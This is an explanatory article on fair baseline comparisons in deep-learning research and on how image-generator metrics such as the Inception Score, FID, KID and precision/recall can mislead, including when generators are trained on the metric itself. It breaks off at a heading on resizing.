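# Fair baseline comparison in deep-learning research

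## What a claim of beating a baseline rests on

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. Much of its literature consists of proposals for new network architectures, loss functions or optimizers. To show that a proposal is worth adopting, researchers compare it with a baseline, an existing or simple method that serves as the control. They usually do this on a benchmark, a fixed task with data, rules and a metric, which is a rule for turning a model's output into a number. They report these numbers in a table, where the new method's is usually the best.

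When other researchers repeat a comparison more carefully, the reported gain often shrinks and sometimes vanishes. The cause is often a weak baseline, one that is outdated, badly tuned or run incorrectly, so beating it shows little. Researchers can introduce a weak baseline unintentionally through the way they produce the numbers.

### From a training run to a results table

Take the smallest possible network. It has one adjustable number, a weight *w*, and it turns an input *x* into the prediction *wx*. Suppose there is a single training example, with *x* = 2 and correct answer 6, and that *w* starts at 1. The prediction is then 2. A loss function measures how wrong that is; with squared error the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2(*wx* − 6)*x* = −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Training takes a step against the slope:

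new *w* = old *w* − (learning rate × slope)

With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* towards 3, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same step overshoots to 5.8, the loss rises to 31.36, and every later step increases it further.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a value the researcher chooses before training rather than one determined by the data. Real networks have millions or billions of weights and many hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the number of steps and the number of examples per step. But the main hazard for comparisons is already present in the toy case, which is that a good method trained with a bad learning rate gives results that look like those of a bad method.

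Chance also affects the score. The software randomly draws the initial weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines those draws. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks and usually slightly different scores.

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs. They train on 8,000 and hold back 1,000 as validation data, which they use to compare hyperparameter settings and keep the one that scores best. That score will tend to be a little too high, because the team picked the setting for its high score. So they set aside the last 1,000 photographs as test data and use them only once, at the end, to get the score they report. If they change something after seeing the test score, they have used the test data as validation data.

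The finished table might rest on the following work (the figures are invented):

| Method | Where the number comes from | Settings tried | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | The team's own run, default settings | 1 | 90.2% |
| Older method | Copied from the paper that introduced it | Unknown | 91.0% |
| New method | The team's own run | 40 | 91.8% |

A published table may well omit the two middle columns. A lead of 0.8 points on 1,000 test photographs amounts to eight more photographs classified correctly. Readers can't tell from the accuracies alone whether that lead came from the new idea, the 40 settings, a lucky seed, or some difference in how the older team prepared its images.

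Generative adversarial networks (GANs) became a hard case for fair comparison because image generators, unlike classifiers, have no right answers to check against. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the design, which trains two networks together. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into a sample, such as an image, and the discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. Researchers train *D* to give values near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones, while training *G* to push *D*(*G*(*z*)) towards 1, in the original version by minimizing log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))). The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police; the counterfeiter succeeds only when the fake money is indistinguishable from real money. Each generator's loss depends on its own discriminator, so a low loss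 can mean either a good generator or a poor discriminator. Comparing two GANs therefore requires a separate score, and dozens of variants appeared while the field had no agreed score.

### Three claims that one table can carry

Authors use tables like the one above to make at least three different claims, and each can be true while the others are false. Readers tend to take such a table as showing that "the new method is better".

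The most modest claim is that a system has the highest published score on a benchmark. This requires the same test data, the same metric computed in the same way, a thorough search for earlier scores, and a test set that was not used to choose the winner. It does not require equal effort on both sides. The record holder may have used a bigger network or ten times the tuning, because the claim is only about the finished system's score, not what produced it.

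Someone deciding which method to adopt instead wants to know which is better for a given tuning budget, meaning the number of hyperparameter settings tried or the compute used to try them. Both methods then have to run on the same data with the same budget, and with enough seeds that luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. The claim should state the budget, because the ranking can change with it. A method with few hyperparameters may win when each method gets five tries and lose when each gets five hundred. In the invented table, the new method had 40 tries and the simple baseline had one, so the table gives almost no support to this kind of claim.

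Other researchers are usually most interested in the causal claim that a particular component produces the gain. Supporting it requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces the component while keeping the rest of the training recipe (data, schedule, optimizer, length) the same. Suppose the new cat-and-dog method combines a new kind of layer with a longer training schedule. If the team removes the layer, keeps the long schedule, retunes, and still gets 91.8%, the layer contributed nothing to the gain, even if 91.8% is a record.

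A real improvement over a baseline doesn't show that every proposed technique contributed to it. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, recall that the 2012 paper that transformed results on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, proposed several techniques together and had no ablation studies. Researchers later found that several of those techniques were unnecessary, although the record itself was real.

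### Why the table leans towards the new method

The best measurement of the bias toward newly introduced methods comes from outside deep learning. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) studied methods for cleaning raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They compared how pairs of methods performed in the paper introducing the newer one and in later papers by people who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers, but 64.3% of 77 comparisons in the later ones, with ties counting as half.

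Because each pair serves as its own control, ordinary progress cannot explain the drop. Progress can explain why the neutral figure stays above 50%, because newer methods were better on average, though much less reliably than their inventors' tables suggested. The study recorded which method won but not by how much, the person extracting the results knew which papers were which, and the comparisons overlap too much for proper confidence intervals. I would not assume the exact gap applies to neural networks, and Buchka and colleagues' own caveats don't support doing so.

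The causes of this bias, though, are common to any field in which inventors evaluate their own inventions, and none of them requires bad faith.

Researchers choose the study design in which their own method is compared with others. To test how much this matters, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two methods for the same task, reproduced each paper's results, and then evaluated each method on the other paper's study design. They did this for two tasks in biostatistics, and three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's design, mainly because of the different data sets. For sorting cancers into subtypes, one paper had used 34 data sets and three competing methods, while the other had used ten data sets and nine competitors. The only competitor common to both papers ran with different settings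 in each. Four methods is a very small sample, and Nießl and colleagues note that differences in expertise and field of application may explain part of the drop. A method's better results in its own paper therefore need not reflect favouritism, since people test on the data they know. At the level of whole fields, *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how peer-review norms, investment and social pressure help to decide which benchmarks become standard.

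Authors also spend the most time on their own method, so they know its hyperparameters and notice when it performs badly. Buchka and colleagues give the example of researchers who look for a bug when their new method produces a strangely bad result, but simply record the result when a competing method does the same. In a sample review from the 2026 reviewer guide of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the reviewer raises the same suspicion about a reinforcement-learning paper. The proposed method beat the standard method DQN on two small control problems but lost to it on the Atari game Pong. The reviewer points out that DQN's default design is well tuned for Atari, so it may have lost on the other two problems only because nobody had tuned it for them.

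A claimed win also depends on when the team stops trying variants. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, the baseline's score equals its true average, and each new variant of the method is equally likely to score above or below it by luck. A team that keeps trying variants until one wins will succeed within five attempts 31 times out of 32. Each attempt feels like ordinary research, such as fixing a flaw in the first version. But few teams keep going after a win to see whether the baseline could match it.

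Publication also filters which comparisons readers see. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed articles on classification methods from seven journals. Of the 55 that compared methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method, and all 43 reported that it was superior or at least competitive. Of the 12 that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner. In research that applies machine learning to the equations of fluid flow, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found 232 articles whose abstracts mention positive or negative results. Of these abstracts, 220 give only positive results and none gives only negative ones. Some of this imbalance is innocent, since people abandon ideas that fail, but it still means that readers mostly see the ideas that worked.

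How far reviewers demand wins over baselines is less clear than researchers' complaints suggest. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper calling for the publication of negative results, argue that performance has become a stand-in for a paper's worth because it is easier to measure. ICLR, however, tells its reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself grounds for rejection. NeurIPS (2026), another leading conference, lets authors label a submission "Negative Results", but warns that the bar for significance and originality in that category is high. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that reviewers' overall ratings track their scores for "contribution" most closely, followed by their scores for "soundness". This is consistent with the complaint but doesn't prove it, because a paper can contribute things other than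 better benchmark results.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) sensibly proposes treating the evaluation in a method's own paper as provisional by default, with few exceptions. Such an evaluation may be biased and still reach the right conclusion. In Buchka and colleagues' neutral comparisons, the newer method still won more often than it lost.

### The critics of 2018 and the case for competition

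In 2018, D. Sculley and three colleagues presented a short paper at ICLR called *Winner's Curse?*, after the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. They argued that empirical rigor had not kept up with empirical advances. They blamed a "research and publication culture that emphasizes wins", meaning demonstrations that a new method beats previous ones on some task, whereas the goal of science, they wrote, is knowledge. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019), which extended their argument to information retrieval, notes that they cited several papers in which apparent advances in neural networks could have come from something as mundane as better hyperparameter tuning.

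Lipton and Steinhardt's essay appeared the same year and covers more ground, including decorative mathematics and loose language. One problem it describes bears on baselines: a failure to identify the sources of empirical gains. Authors propose many changes at once without a proper ablation, when sometimes a single change produced the whole gain. Their main example is a study of language models by Melis and colleagues, which found that a series of published improvements credited to clever architectures actually came from better tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a network design from 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that the field might have gained more from the tuning details than from the architectures.

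They speculate that the causes are complacency from the field's success, growth that has outpaced the supply of experienced reviewers, and rewards from press and investors. As one remedy, they want reviewers to ask whether a worse version of the paper would have had an easier time in review. For example, they would rank a paper with one simple idea that helps and two negative results above a paper that bundles three ideas, without ablations, for the same improvement. They fear that, under usual reviewing habits, the bundle looks like more work.

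In 2020 a news report in the journal *Science* collected several failed comparisons. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists the cases, which include the LSTM and a 2018 study in which the original GAN performed as well as newer versions once it had more computation for its hyperparameter search. Recent information-retrieval models failed to outscore a system from 2009, and a review of network pruning found no clear gain over a decade. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* quotes the report as saying that core progress had "stalled in some fields", with product recommendation as another example. The cases show that the problem can waste years of work in a subfield, but they don't show how often it does, because the reporter chose them for being failures.

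One defence of competing on benchmark scores is that it has worked. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based on interviews and computational analysis, describes how AI researchers from the 1950s to the late 1980s relied on free exploration, peer review and theoretical consensus to judge their own progress. That approach failed, and funders withdrew. The US government then pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest, and the resulting benchmarking helped bring about deep learning. This causal claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun history without the benchmarks, but the failure of the earlier approach is a reason to be cautious about abolishing them.

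Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts compared research to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which takes many quick, noisy steps and tends to arrive sooner than a procedure that takes slow, exact ones. They suggested that a field of hasty papers might also progress faster. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the gains in the 2012 ImageNet results were so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worthwhile. But they doubt that haste explains deep learning's success. Many of the papers behind its rise were careful empirical studies, for instance of how to search for hyperparameters or how different activation functions behave, and the checks Lipton and Steinhardt ask for often take only a few extra days.

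They also consider a division of labour, in which some researchers produce ideas and others test which ones hold up. The idea is attractive, and medicine does something similar. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that nobody would accept medical journals that published only small early trials of new drugs and no large later ones. Machine learning has had too few people testing ideas. Karl and colleagues observe that a researcher who reimplements and benchmarks existing methods could have proposed a new one with the same effort, and had a much better chance of publication.

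## Choosing a metric for image generators

A good image generator makes new pictures that look real, and it produces the full range of them rather than repeating one good picture. Researchers have proposed many metrics for these qualities, and the choice of metric can change which generator wins a comparison.

### Why GANs had no common score

Before GANs, researchers usually scored a generative model by its likelihood. Such a model assigns a probability (strictly, a probability density) to every possible image. To compute the score, researchers average the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each of a set of real images left out of training. A higher average is better, since a model that has learned what photographs look like should assign new photographs a high probability.

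A GAN generates samples but doesn't give their probabilities. Computing the probability of a particular photograph would require finding every list of random numbers that the generator turns into it, which nobody can do for a large network. For most photographs no such list exists, because the generator usually starts from far fewer numbers than an image has pixels and so can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images.

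Each GAN's training loss depends on its own discriminator, and the formula for the loss also differs between variants. The original loss uses the logarithm of a probability, whereas the discriminator in the Wasserstein GAN, a 2017 variant, can output any number, so the loss is on a different scale. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) noted in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that GANs "lack an objective function", which makes it difficult to compare different models.

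Researchers can judge an image generator by looking at its pictures, which *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) still described as the most important decider of a model's success. Salimans and colleagues tried to make this systematic by paying online workers to tell generated images from real ones. For handwritten digits, the workers were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, compared with 50% for guessing. But the results depended on how the task was set up and how motivated the workers were. Telling workers about their mistakes made them better at spotting flaws and changed the results drastically. Scores from two teams that gave different instructions would therefore not be comparable. A person looking at a few dozen pictures is also unlikely to notice if some kinds of picture are missing or if one is a copy of a training image.

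### When likelihood and appearance come apart

Some researchers tried to estimate a likelihood from samples alone, using the Parzen window method. They generated images (commonly 10,000), placed a small bell curve around each, treated the sum of the curves as the model's distribution, and computed how probable the test images were under it. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) used this method to compare GANs. The method performs poorly on high-dimensional data, as the paper notes, but it was the best available for such models.

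Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that Parzen window estimates of likelihood can rank image generators poorly. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a GAN scored 225 and samples from the true distribution scored 243, but a simple model based on k-means, an old method for grouping similar data points, scored 313. A metric that scores k-means above the real data can't be trusted to rank models. Using more samples helps little, since even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels the estimate stayed far from the true likelihood. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), annealed importance sampling is about a hundred times as accurate and good enough for comparing models.

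An exact likelihood would still leave open how the pictures look, and Theis and colleagues have a short argument for this. Let *p* be an excellent model and *q* a model that produces pure noise. Build a mixture that draws from *p* once in a hundred times and from *q* otherwise, so that 99% of its images are noise. For any test image *x*,

log(0.01 *p*(*x*) + 0.99 *q*(*x*)) ≥ log(0.01 *p*(*x*)) = log *p*(*x*) − log 100

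and log 100 is about 4.61. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands. The mixture loses at most 4.61, so it keeps nearly all of its likelihood while almost every picture it makes is worthless.

If *q* outputs stored training images instead of noise, 99% of the pictures look perfect, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61. A lookup table of training images alone also produces convincing pictures, but its likelihood on new images is very poor.

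Likelihood can still be useful. The mixture that mostly produces noise would still do well at filling in the missing part of a real photograph, because *p* assigns a real photograph a much higher probability than the noise model *q* does, so *q* has almost no effect on the result. Theis and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a model on its intended application. Compressing images requires assigning a reasonable probability to every plausible image, whereas restoring a damaged image may require only one plausible result.

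### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues replaced the human judges with Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each generated image *x*, Inception outputs a probability *p*(*y*|*x*) for every label *y*. If the image shows a clear object, one label should get nearly all the probability. Averaging over all the generated images gives *p*(*y*), which should be spread over many labels if the images are varied. The Inception Score combines the two:

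IS = exp(average over *x* of KL(*p*(*y*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*y*)))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the sum over labels of *p*(*y*|*x*) log(*p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*(*y*)).

Suppose the only labels are cat and dog, and a generator makes unmistakable cats half the time and unmistakable dogs the other half. The classifier gives each image the probabilities (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the average is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is log 2 for every image, so the score is 2, the highest possible with two labels. If the images are blurry and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.9, the divergence falls to 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37 and the score to about 1.45. A generator that makes only unmistakable cats gets the minimum score of 1, because each image's probabilities equal the average.

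The score ignores variety within a label, so a generator that alternates between one perfect cat image and one perfect dog image also scores 2. The formula uses no real images, so a generator can score high without producing images that resemble real ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232 for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs and scores above 250 for every generator in its main comparison.

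### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, brought the real images in. They used the same Inception network but ignored its labels and took the 2,048 numbers that it computes just before them, called features. They ran the real training images and 50,000 generated images through the network. For each set they computed the mean of the features and their covariance, a table recording how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) treats each set as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, and measures the distance between the two:

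FID = ‖*m* − *m*ᵣ‖² + Tr(*C* + *C*ᵣ − 2(*CC*ᵣ)^½)

Here *m* and *C* are the mean and covariance for the generated images, *m*ᵣ and *C*ᵣ are those for the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Despite its name, FID is a squared distance. A lower FID is better.

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature follows N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for real images and N(0.5, 0.8²) for generated ones, FID is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. The 0.25 comes from the shifted mean, perhaps because the generated images are all a little blurred, and the 0.04 comes from their lack of variety. With the right mean, a standard deviation of either 0.8 or 1.2 would give an FID of 0.04, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the images vary too little or too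 much.

FID depends only on means and covariances, so differences that leave those unchanged don't affect it. For example, suppose each "image" is a single number, the real values follow N(0, 1), and the generator outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so FID is exactly 0, even though the generator never produces values near 0, where the real values are most common.

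To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities' faces in six ways, including blur, noise, black rectangles and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in all six cases, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or changed in the wrong direction. The result is useful, but the test favoured FID because the Inception Score depends on Inception's labels, and hardly any of those relate to faces. Heusel and colleagues were also evaluating a metric they had invented themselves. In the same paper, they used FID to show that their new way of training GANs worked, and they stopped each training run when the best models' FID was no longer falling.

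### KID, precision and recall

FID estimated from a limited number of images is too high on average. If two samples of 100 values are both drawn from N(0, 1), their means will differ by chance, and the expected squared difference is 0.02 even though the true distance is zero. FID compares the means of 2,048 features and the covariance of every pair, so these errors add up. FID between two separate sets of 2,000 real CIFAR-10 images is about 24, but with 25,000 images in each set it is about 2. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a more efficient replacement, explains that the covariance estimate is degenerate unless there are more images than features, which is why evaluations usually use 10,000 or 50,000 images.

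*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to avoid this bias. KID uses the same features but compares them in pairs, with the similarity function

*k*(*x*, *y*) = (*x*·*y*/*d* + 1)³

where *d* is the number of features. Add the average similarity between two real images to the average similarity between two generated ones, then subtract twice the average similarity between a real image and a generated one. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is zero on average at any sample size. At 2,000 images the KID of two matching sets was essentially zero, while FID was still quite large. The same paper proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

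KID is also sensitive to skewness because its kernel is cubic. For example, a weighted coin that lands on 2 a fifth of the time and on −0.5 otherwise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its FID against N(0, 1) is 0, but its KID is 2.25. The fair coin, whose FID is also 0, has a KID of 0 because it is symmetric, like N(0, 1).

FID and KID both compress realism and variety into one number. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that a single score can't distinguish the ways generators fail, and proposed two scores instead. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. The version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), which became common, draws a ball around each image's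 features that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and treats the union of the balls as that set's region. Researchers choose *k*; *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), for example, used 4.

Suppose the real images lie at 0 and 1 (two cats) and at 10 and 11 (two dogs) on a single feature. With *k* = 1, every ball has radius 1, so the real region runs from −1 to 2 and from 9 to 12. A generator that makes only cats produces images at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. All four are inside the real region, so precision is 100%. The generated region runs from −0.2 to 1.3 and contains both real cats but neither dog, so recall is 50%. Researchers call a cluster of similar images, such as the dogs here, a mode, and they call the failure to produce one mode dropping.

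Precision and recall are easy to misread on their own. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) tested a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it over many steps. Its guidance setting controls how strongly it pushes each image towards the requested label. At the highest guidance tested, precision could be as high as 0.89 while recall fell to 0.025, meaning the images were typical of their class but nearly all alike. Higher precision is also not always better. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, real photographs had a precision of 0.75, while several generators had more than 0.80.

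### Which failures the metrics catch

| Metric | Dropped modes | Memorised training images | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by eye | Hard to notice in a small sample | No | Yes |
| Inception Score | Only when whole labels disappear | No | Sometimes |
| FID | Yes | No | Usually |
| KID | Yes | No | Usually |
| Precision | No | No | Yes, if blurred images leave the real region |
| Recall | Yes, by design | No | Not by design |

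Chen tested how well these entries hold for small samples. In one test, Chen took the features of 200 real images, altered another 200, and recorded how often each metric detected the change at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were missing, FID detected the change 93% of the time, KID 88% and recall only 10%. When every class was present but all the features had moved 5% closer to their average, recall detected the change 68% of the time, FID 8% and KID 6%. Recall's failure on missing classes is surprising because it is meant to measure coverage, but with so few images the balls may be large enough to cover the gaps.

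No metric in the table detects copying. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, imagine a "copycat" that outputs its training images. The copycat's FID is 0 under the standard procedure, which compares generated images with the training set. Its precision and recall against the training set are also perfect. Computing FID against held-out test images helps only somewhat, because the copycat still beat the best models of the time.

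A common check for memorisation is to show generated images beside their nearest neighbours in the training set. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels, which hardly changes how it looks, gave it a different nearest neighbour by pixel distance. A generator that stores slightly shifted training images could therefore pass this check.

Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed a metric that penalises copies of training images. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) tested a memorisation measure derived from an earlier version of that metric and found that it correlated poorly with the share of copies found directly. Two other memorisation metrics gave nearly the same values when Stein and colleagues replaced the training images with test images that the generators had never seen, so those metrics were mostly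 measuring something other than memorisation. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with a calibrated pixel distance, which is laborious. They found exact copies from most generators trained on CIFAR-10 but no conclusive evidence of any on three larger datasets. For medical images, where a copy could compromise a patient's privacy, *M3-Score* (2026) reports fidelity, memorisation and coverage as three separate numbers.

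### How FID compares with human judgement

Stein and colleagues also ran what was then the largest human study of image generators. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, covering 41 models and four datasets. Participants saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training set, and said whether it was real. The study rated a model as more realistic the more often participants mistook its images for real ones.

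People judged images from diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four datasets, and about as realistic as GAN images on the fourth, a dataset of faces. FID often ranked the GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human judgments.

Stein and colleagues tested whether FID and human raters disagreed because FID also rewards variety, which nobody can judge from one image at a time. If the diffusion models had made realistic but repetitive images, their worse FID scores would have been justified. But a separate measure of variety within each class did not explain the disagreement. GigaGAN, for instance, was further from the variety of the training data than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID.

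The problem was mainly the features. FID and KID ranked the models almost identically when they used the same feature network, so changing the formula made little difference. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels on a large and varied image collection, brought the Fréchet distance into line with the human judgements. Inception was trained to classify images into 1,000 categories, and on face images FID often depended on features outside the face. The 41 models are now old, but the study is still the best evidence that an FID table can rank whole families of generators in the wrong order.

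### Training on the metric itself

Once researchers optimize a metric directly, it stops being an independent test, just as test data become validation data when a team uses them for tuning. For years FID seemed safe from direct optimization because each evaluation needs about 50,000 images, while a training step uses perhaps 1,000. Earlier attempts computed the distance from a single small batch, which made the estimates too noisy.

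Yang and colleagues get around this by keeping running averages of the features' means and covariances over many recent batches, computing the distance from those averages, and adjusting the generator only through the current batch. After this extra training, their best models reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. Real validation photographs, compared with the training photographs in the same way, score 1.68, so by this measure the generated images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. But in a preference study, people still chose real photographs over images from the best generator tested more often than not.

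FDr⁶ is an alternative metric that uses six feature networks. For each network, it divides the generated images' distance from the training set by the real validation images' distance from it, then averages the six ratios. The real validation images score 1 by definition, and a score of 2 means that the generated images are on average twice as far from the training set. Three generators of different designs all reached an FID of 0.72 when trained on Inception features, but their FDr⁶ scores were 4.86, 6.01 and 10.18. The generator that scored 10.18 had started with an FID of 1.97 and an FDr⁶ of 7.66, so its FID improved while its FDr⁶ got worse. This before-and-after comparison is not clean, because the original model took 50 steps to make an image and the retrained model took one.

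The six-network score can be optimized in the same way. Each network's distance fell most when Yang and colleagues trained on that network, and their best overall results came from training on three of the six. Some of the improvement carries over. In one experiment, training on those three cut the ratio under CLIP, which was not used in training, from 23.3 to 9.8. People also preferred the retrained models to the originals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which networks it includes and that, like FID, it relies on means and covariances.

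Because FID relies on Inception features, images can score better than real photographs without resembling them. Chen started from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The finished images were unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference set. KID was practically zero for both.

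The gap between 24.7 and 58.6 exaggerates the problem. With 512 images and 2,048 features, much of the real photographs' 58.6 is estimation error. Chen also fitted the noise images to the same photographs used to score them, an advantage the held-out photographs lacked. A second experiment avoids both problems but uses artificial feature values instead of images. Chen constructed a two-cluster distribution, similar to the fair coin, with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. Its FID was 24.5 at 2,000 samples, against 24.3 for real features, and 2.00 at 25,000, against 1.99. More data therefore do not remove the flaw. However, ordinary generators are unlikely to produce such a distribution by accident, and the experiment is better evidence of what deliberate optimization can do to FID than of the errors in a typical table.

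### The choice of reference images

FID also depends on which real images a team uses for comparison. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better pictures according to ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences. FID also improved on two datasets of faces, but it got worse on ImageNet and two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and Flickr30K.

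Lee and Pak found that how tightly packed a reference dataset is in feature space accounted for 70.7% of the differences between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps. The pattern was just as clear with KID and with DINOv2 features, so switching to DINOv2, as Stein and colleagues recommend, does not remove it. The percentage is not very reliable, though, because it comes from only six datasets and one generator.

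It is also debatable whether FID was wrong in these cases. It followed precision closely on the face datasets, but followed recall more closely on ImageNet and the everyday scenes. Extra steps may have made each picture better but the collection less varied, in which case a metric meant to cover both could reasonably get worse. This makes FID hard to interpret, because the same change can reflect realism on one dataset and variety on another. Lee and Pak suggest using FID with tightly packed datasets such as faces, or reporting the density alongside it.

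### Why researchers still report FID

FID is still the usual choice in 2026. *MIND* calls it the de facto standard, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) and *AdvFD* (2026) describe distances of this kind as standard tools. *Sample-Optimal Estimation* also warns that sampling bias can affect comparisons even at practical sample sizes.

Researchers still use FID partly out of habit, but they also have decent reasons. FID detects many real defects, including noise, most blur and missing classes. A human study on the scale of Stein and colleagues' is not feasible for every training run. Almost every earlier generator already has a published FID, whereas a team that adopts a new metric has to obtain the old models and score them again. Yang and colleagues did this, generating 50,000 images from each public model. No replacement has won general agreement, and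 most candidates were proposed by researchers who also designed the tests that show their advantages.

*FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two models. The paper uses FDr⁶ as its main metric and reports FID only in ablations and an appendix. Its largest model scores 3.08 on FDr⁶, where lower is better, and BAR-L, the strongest earlier model of its type, scores 4.11. On the Inception part of the score alone, BAR-L is ahead, with a ratio of 0.61 against the new model's 1.09. BAR-L's ratio puts its images closer to the training set than real photographs are.

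FeaTok models learn from the features of networks like those in the score, and some versions use the same networks. This overlap probably doesn't explain their whole lead over BAR-L. They also lead under CLIP, at 4.65 against 7.06, and none of these versions learned from CLIP. On FID alone, BAR-L ranks higher.

FID is more reliable for comparing GANs with one another than for comparing GANs with diffusion models, because diffusion models often caused the disagreement that Stein and colleagues found. Even among GANs, it makes sense to choose the metric before seeing the results, report precision and recall with it, and search for copied training images. Small leads are doubtful in any case, since a different seed or FID implementation can change the score.

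## Computing the metric in the same way for everyone

Two teams can report FID on the same dataset and get scores that aren't comparable, because the formula only defines how to compare two sets of features. Each team still has to choose which real images to use, how to resize and store them, which copy of the Inception network to run, and how many images to generate. A different choice at any of these steps can change the score by more than the gain a paper reports.

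In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce published results for a large comparison of GAN variants and found that researchers computed FID in three different ways. Some compared 50,000 generated images with 50,000 training images. Others compared 5,000 generated images with 10,000 test images, using their own implementation of FID, and a third group used 10,000 of each. The resulting scores differed by more than 10% in some cases, so a table that copies scores from papers with different protocols can show a gap caused by the protocols rather than the generators.

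To compute FID, a team first prepares a dataset, often by shrinking the photographs, and trains a generator on it. The team then generates images and may save them as files. The evaluation code resizes real and generated images to 299 by 299 pixels, the size Inception was trained on, and computes FID from their features. Instead of processing the real images themselves, many teams download a file of reference statistics, which are the means and covariances of the real images' features.

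### The reference images

Kurach and colleagues argue for comparing generated images with test images. Most recent ImageNet papers compare them with the training set instead. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026), for example, uses all 1,281,167 training images. Using the training set gives a stable reference, but it rewards a generator that copies training images.

Papers that name the same dataset may not use the same images. For LSUN-Bedroom, a collection of about three million photographs, Kurach and colleagues found that most papers did not make clear how they had cropped or enlarged the images. For FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces, *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) trains its comparison models on all 70,000 at 64 by 64 pixels, but at 256 by 256 it computes the reference statistics from 60,000, because the older model it builds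 on was trained on that subset. Both choices are sensible, but a reader would call either result "FID on FFHQ".

### Resizing

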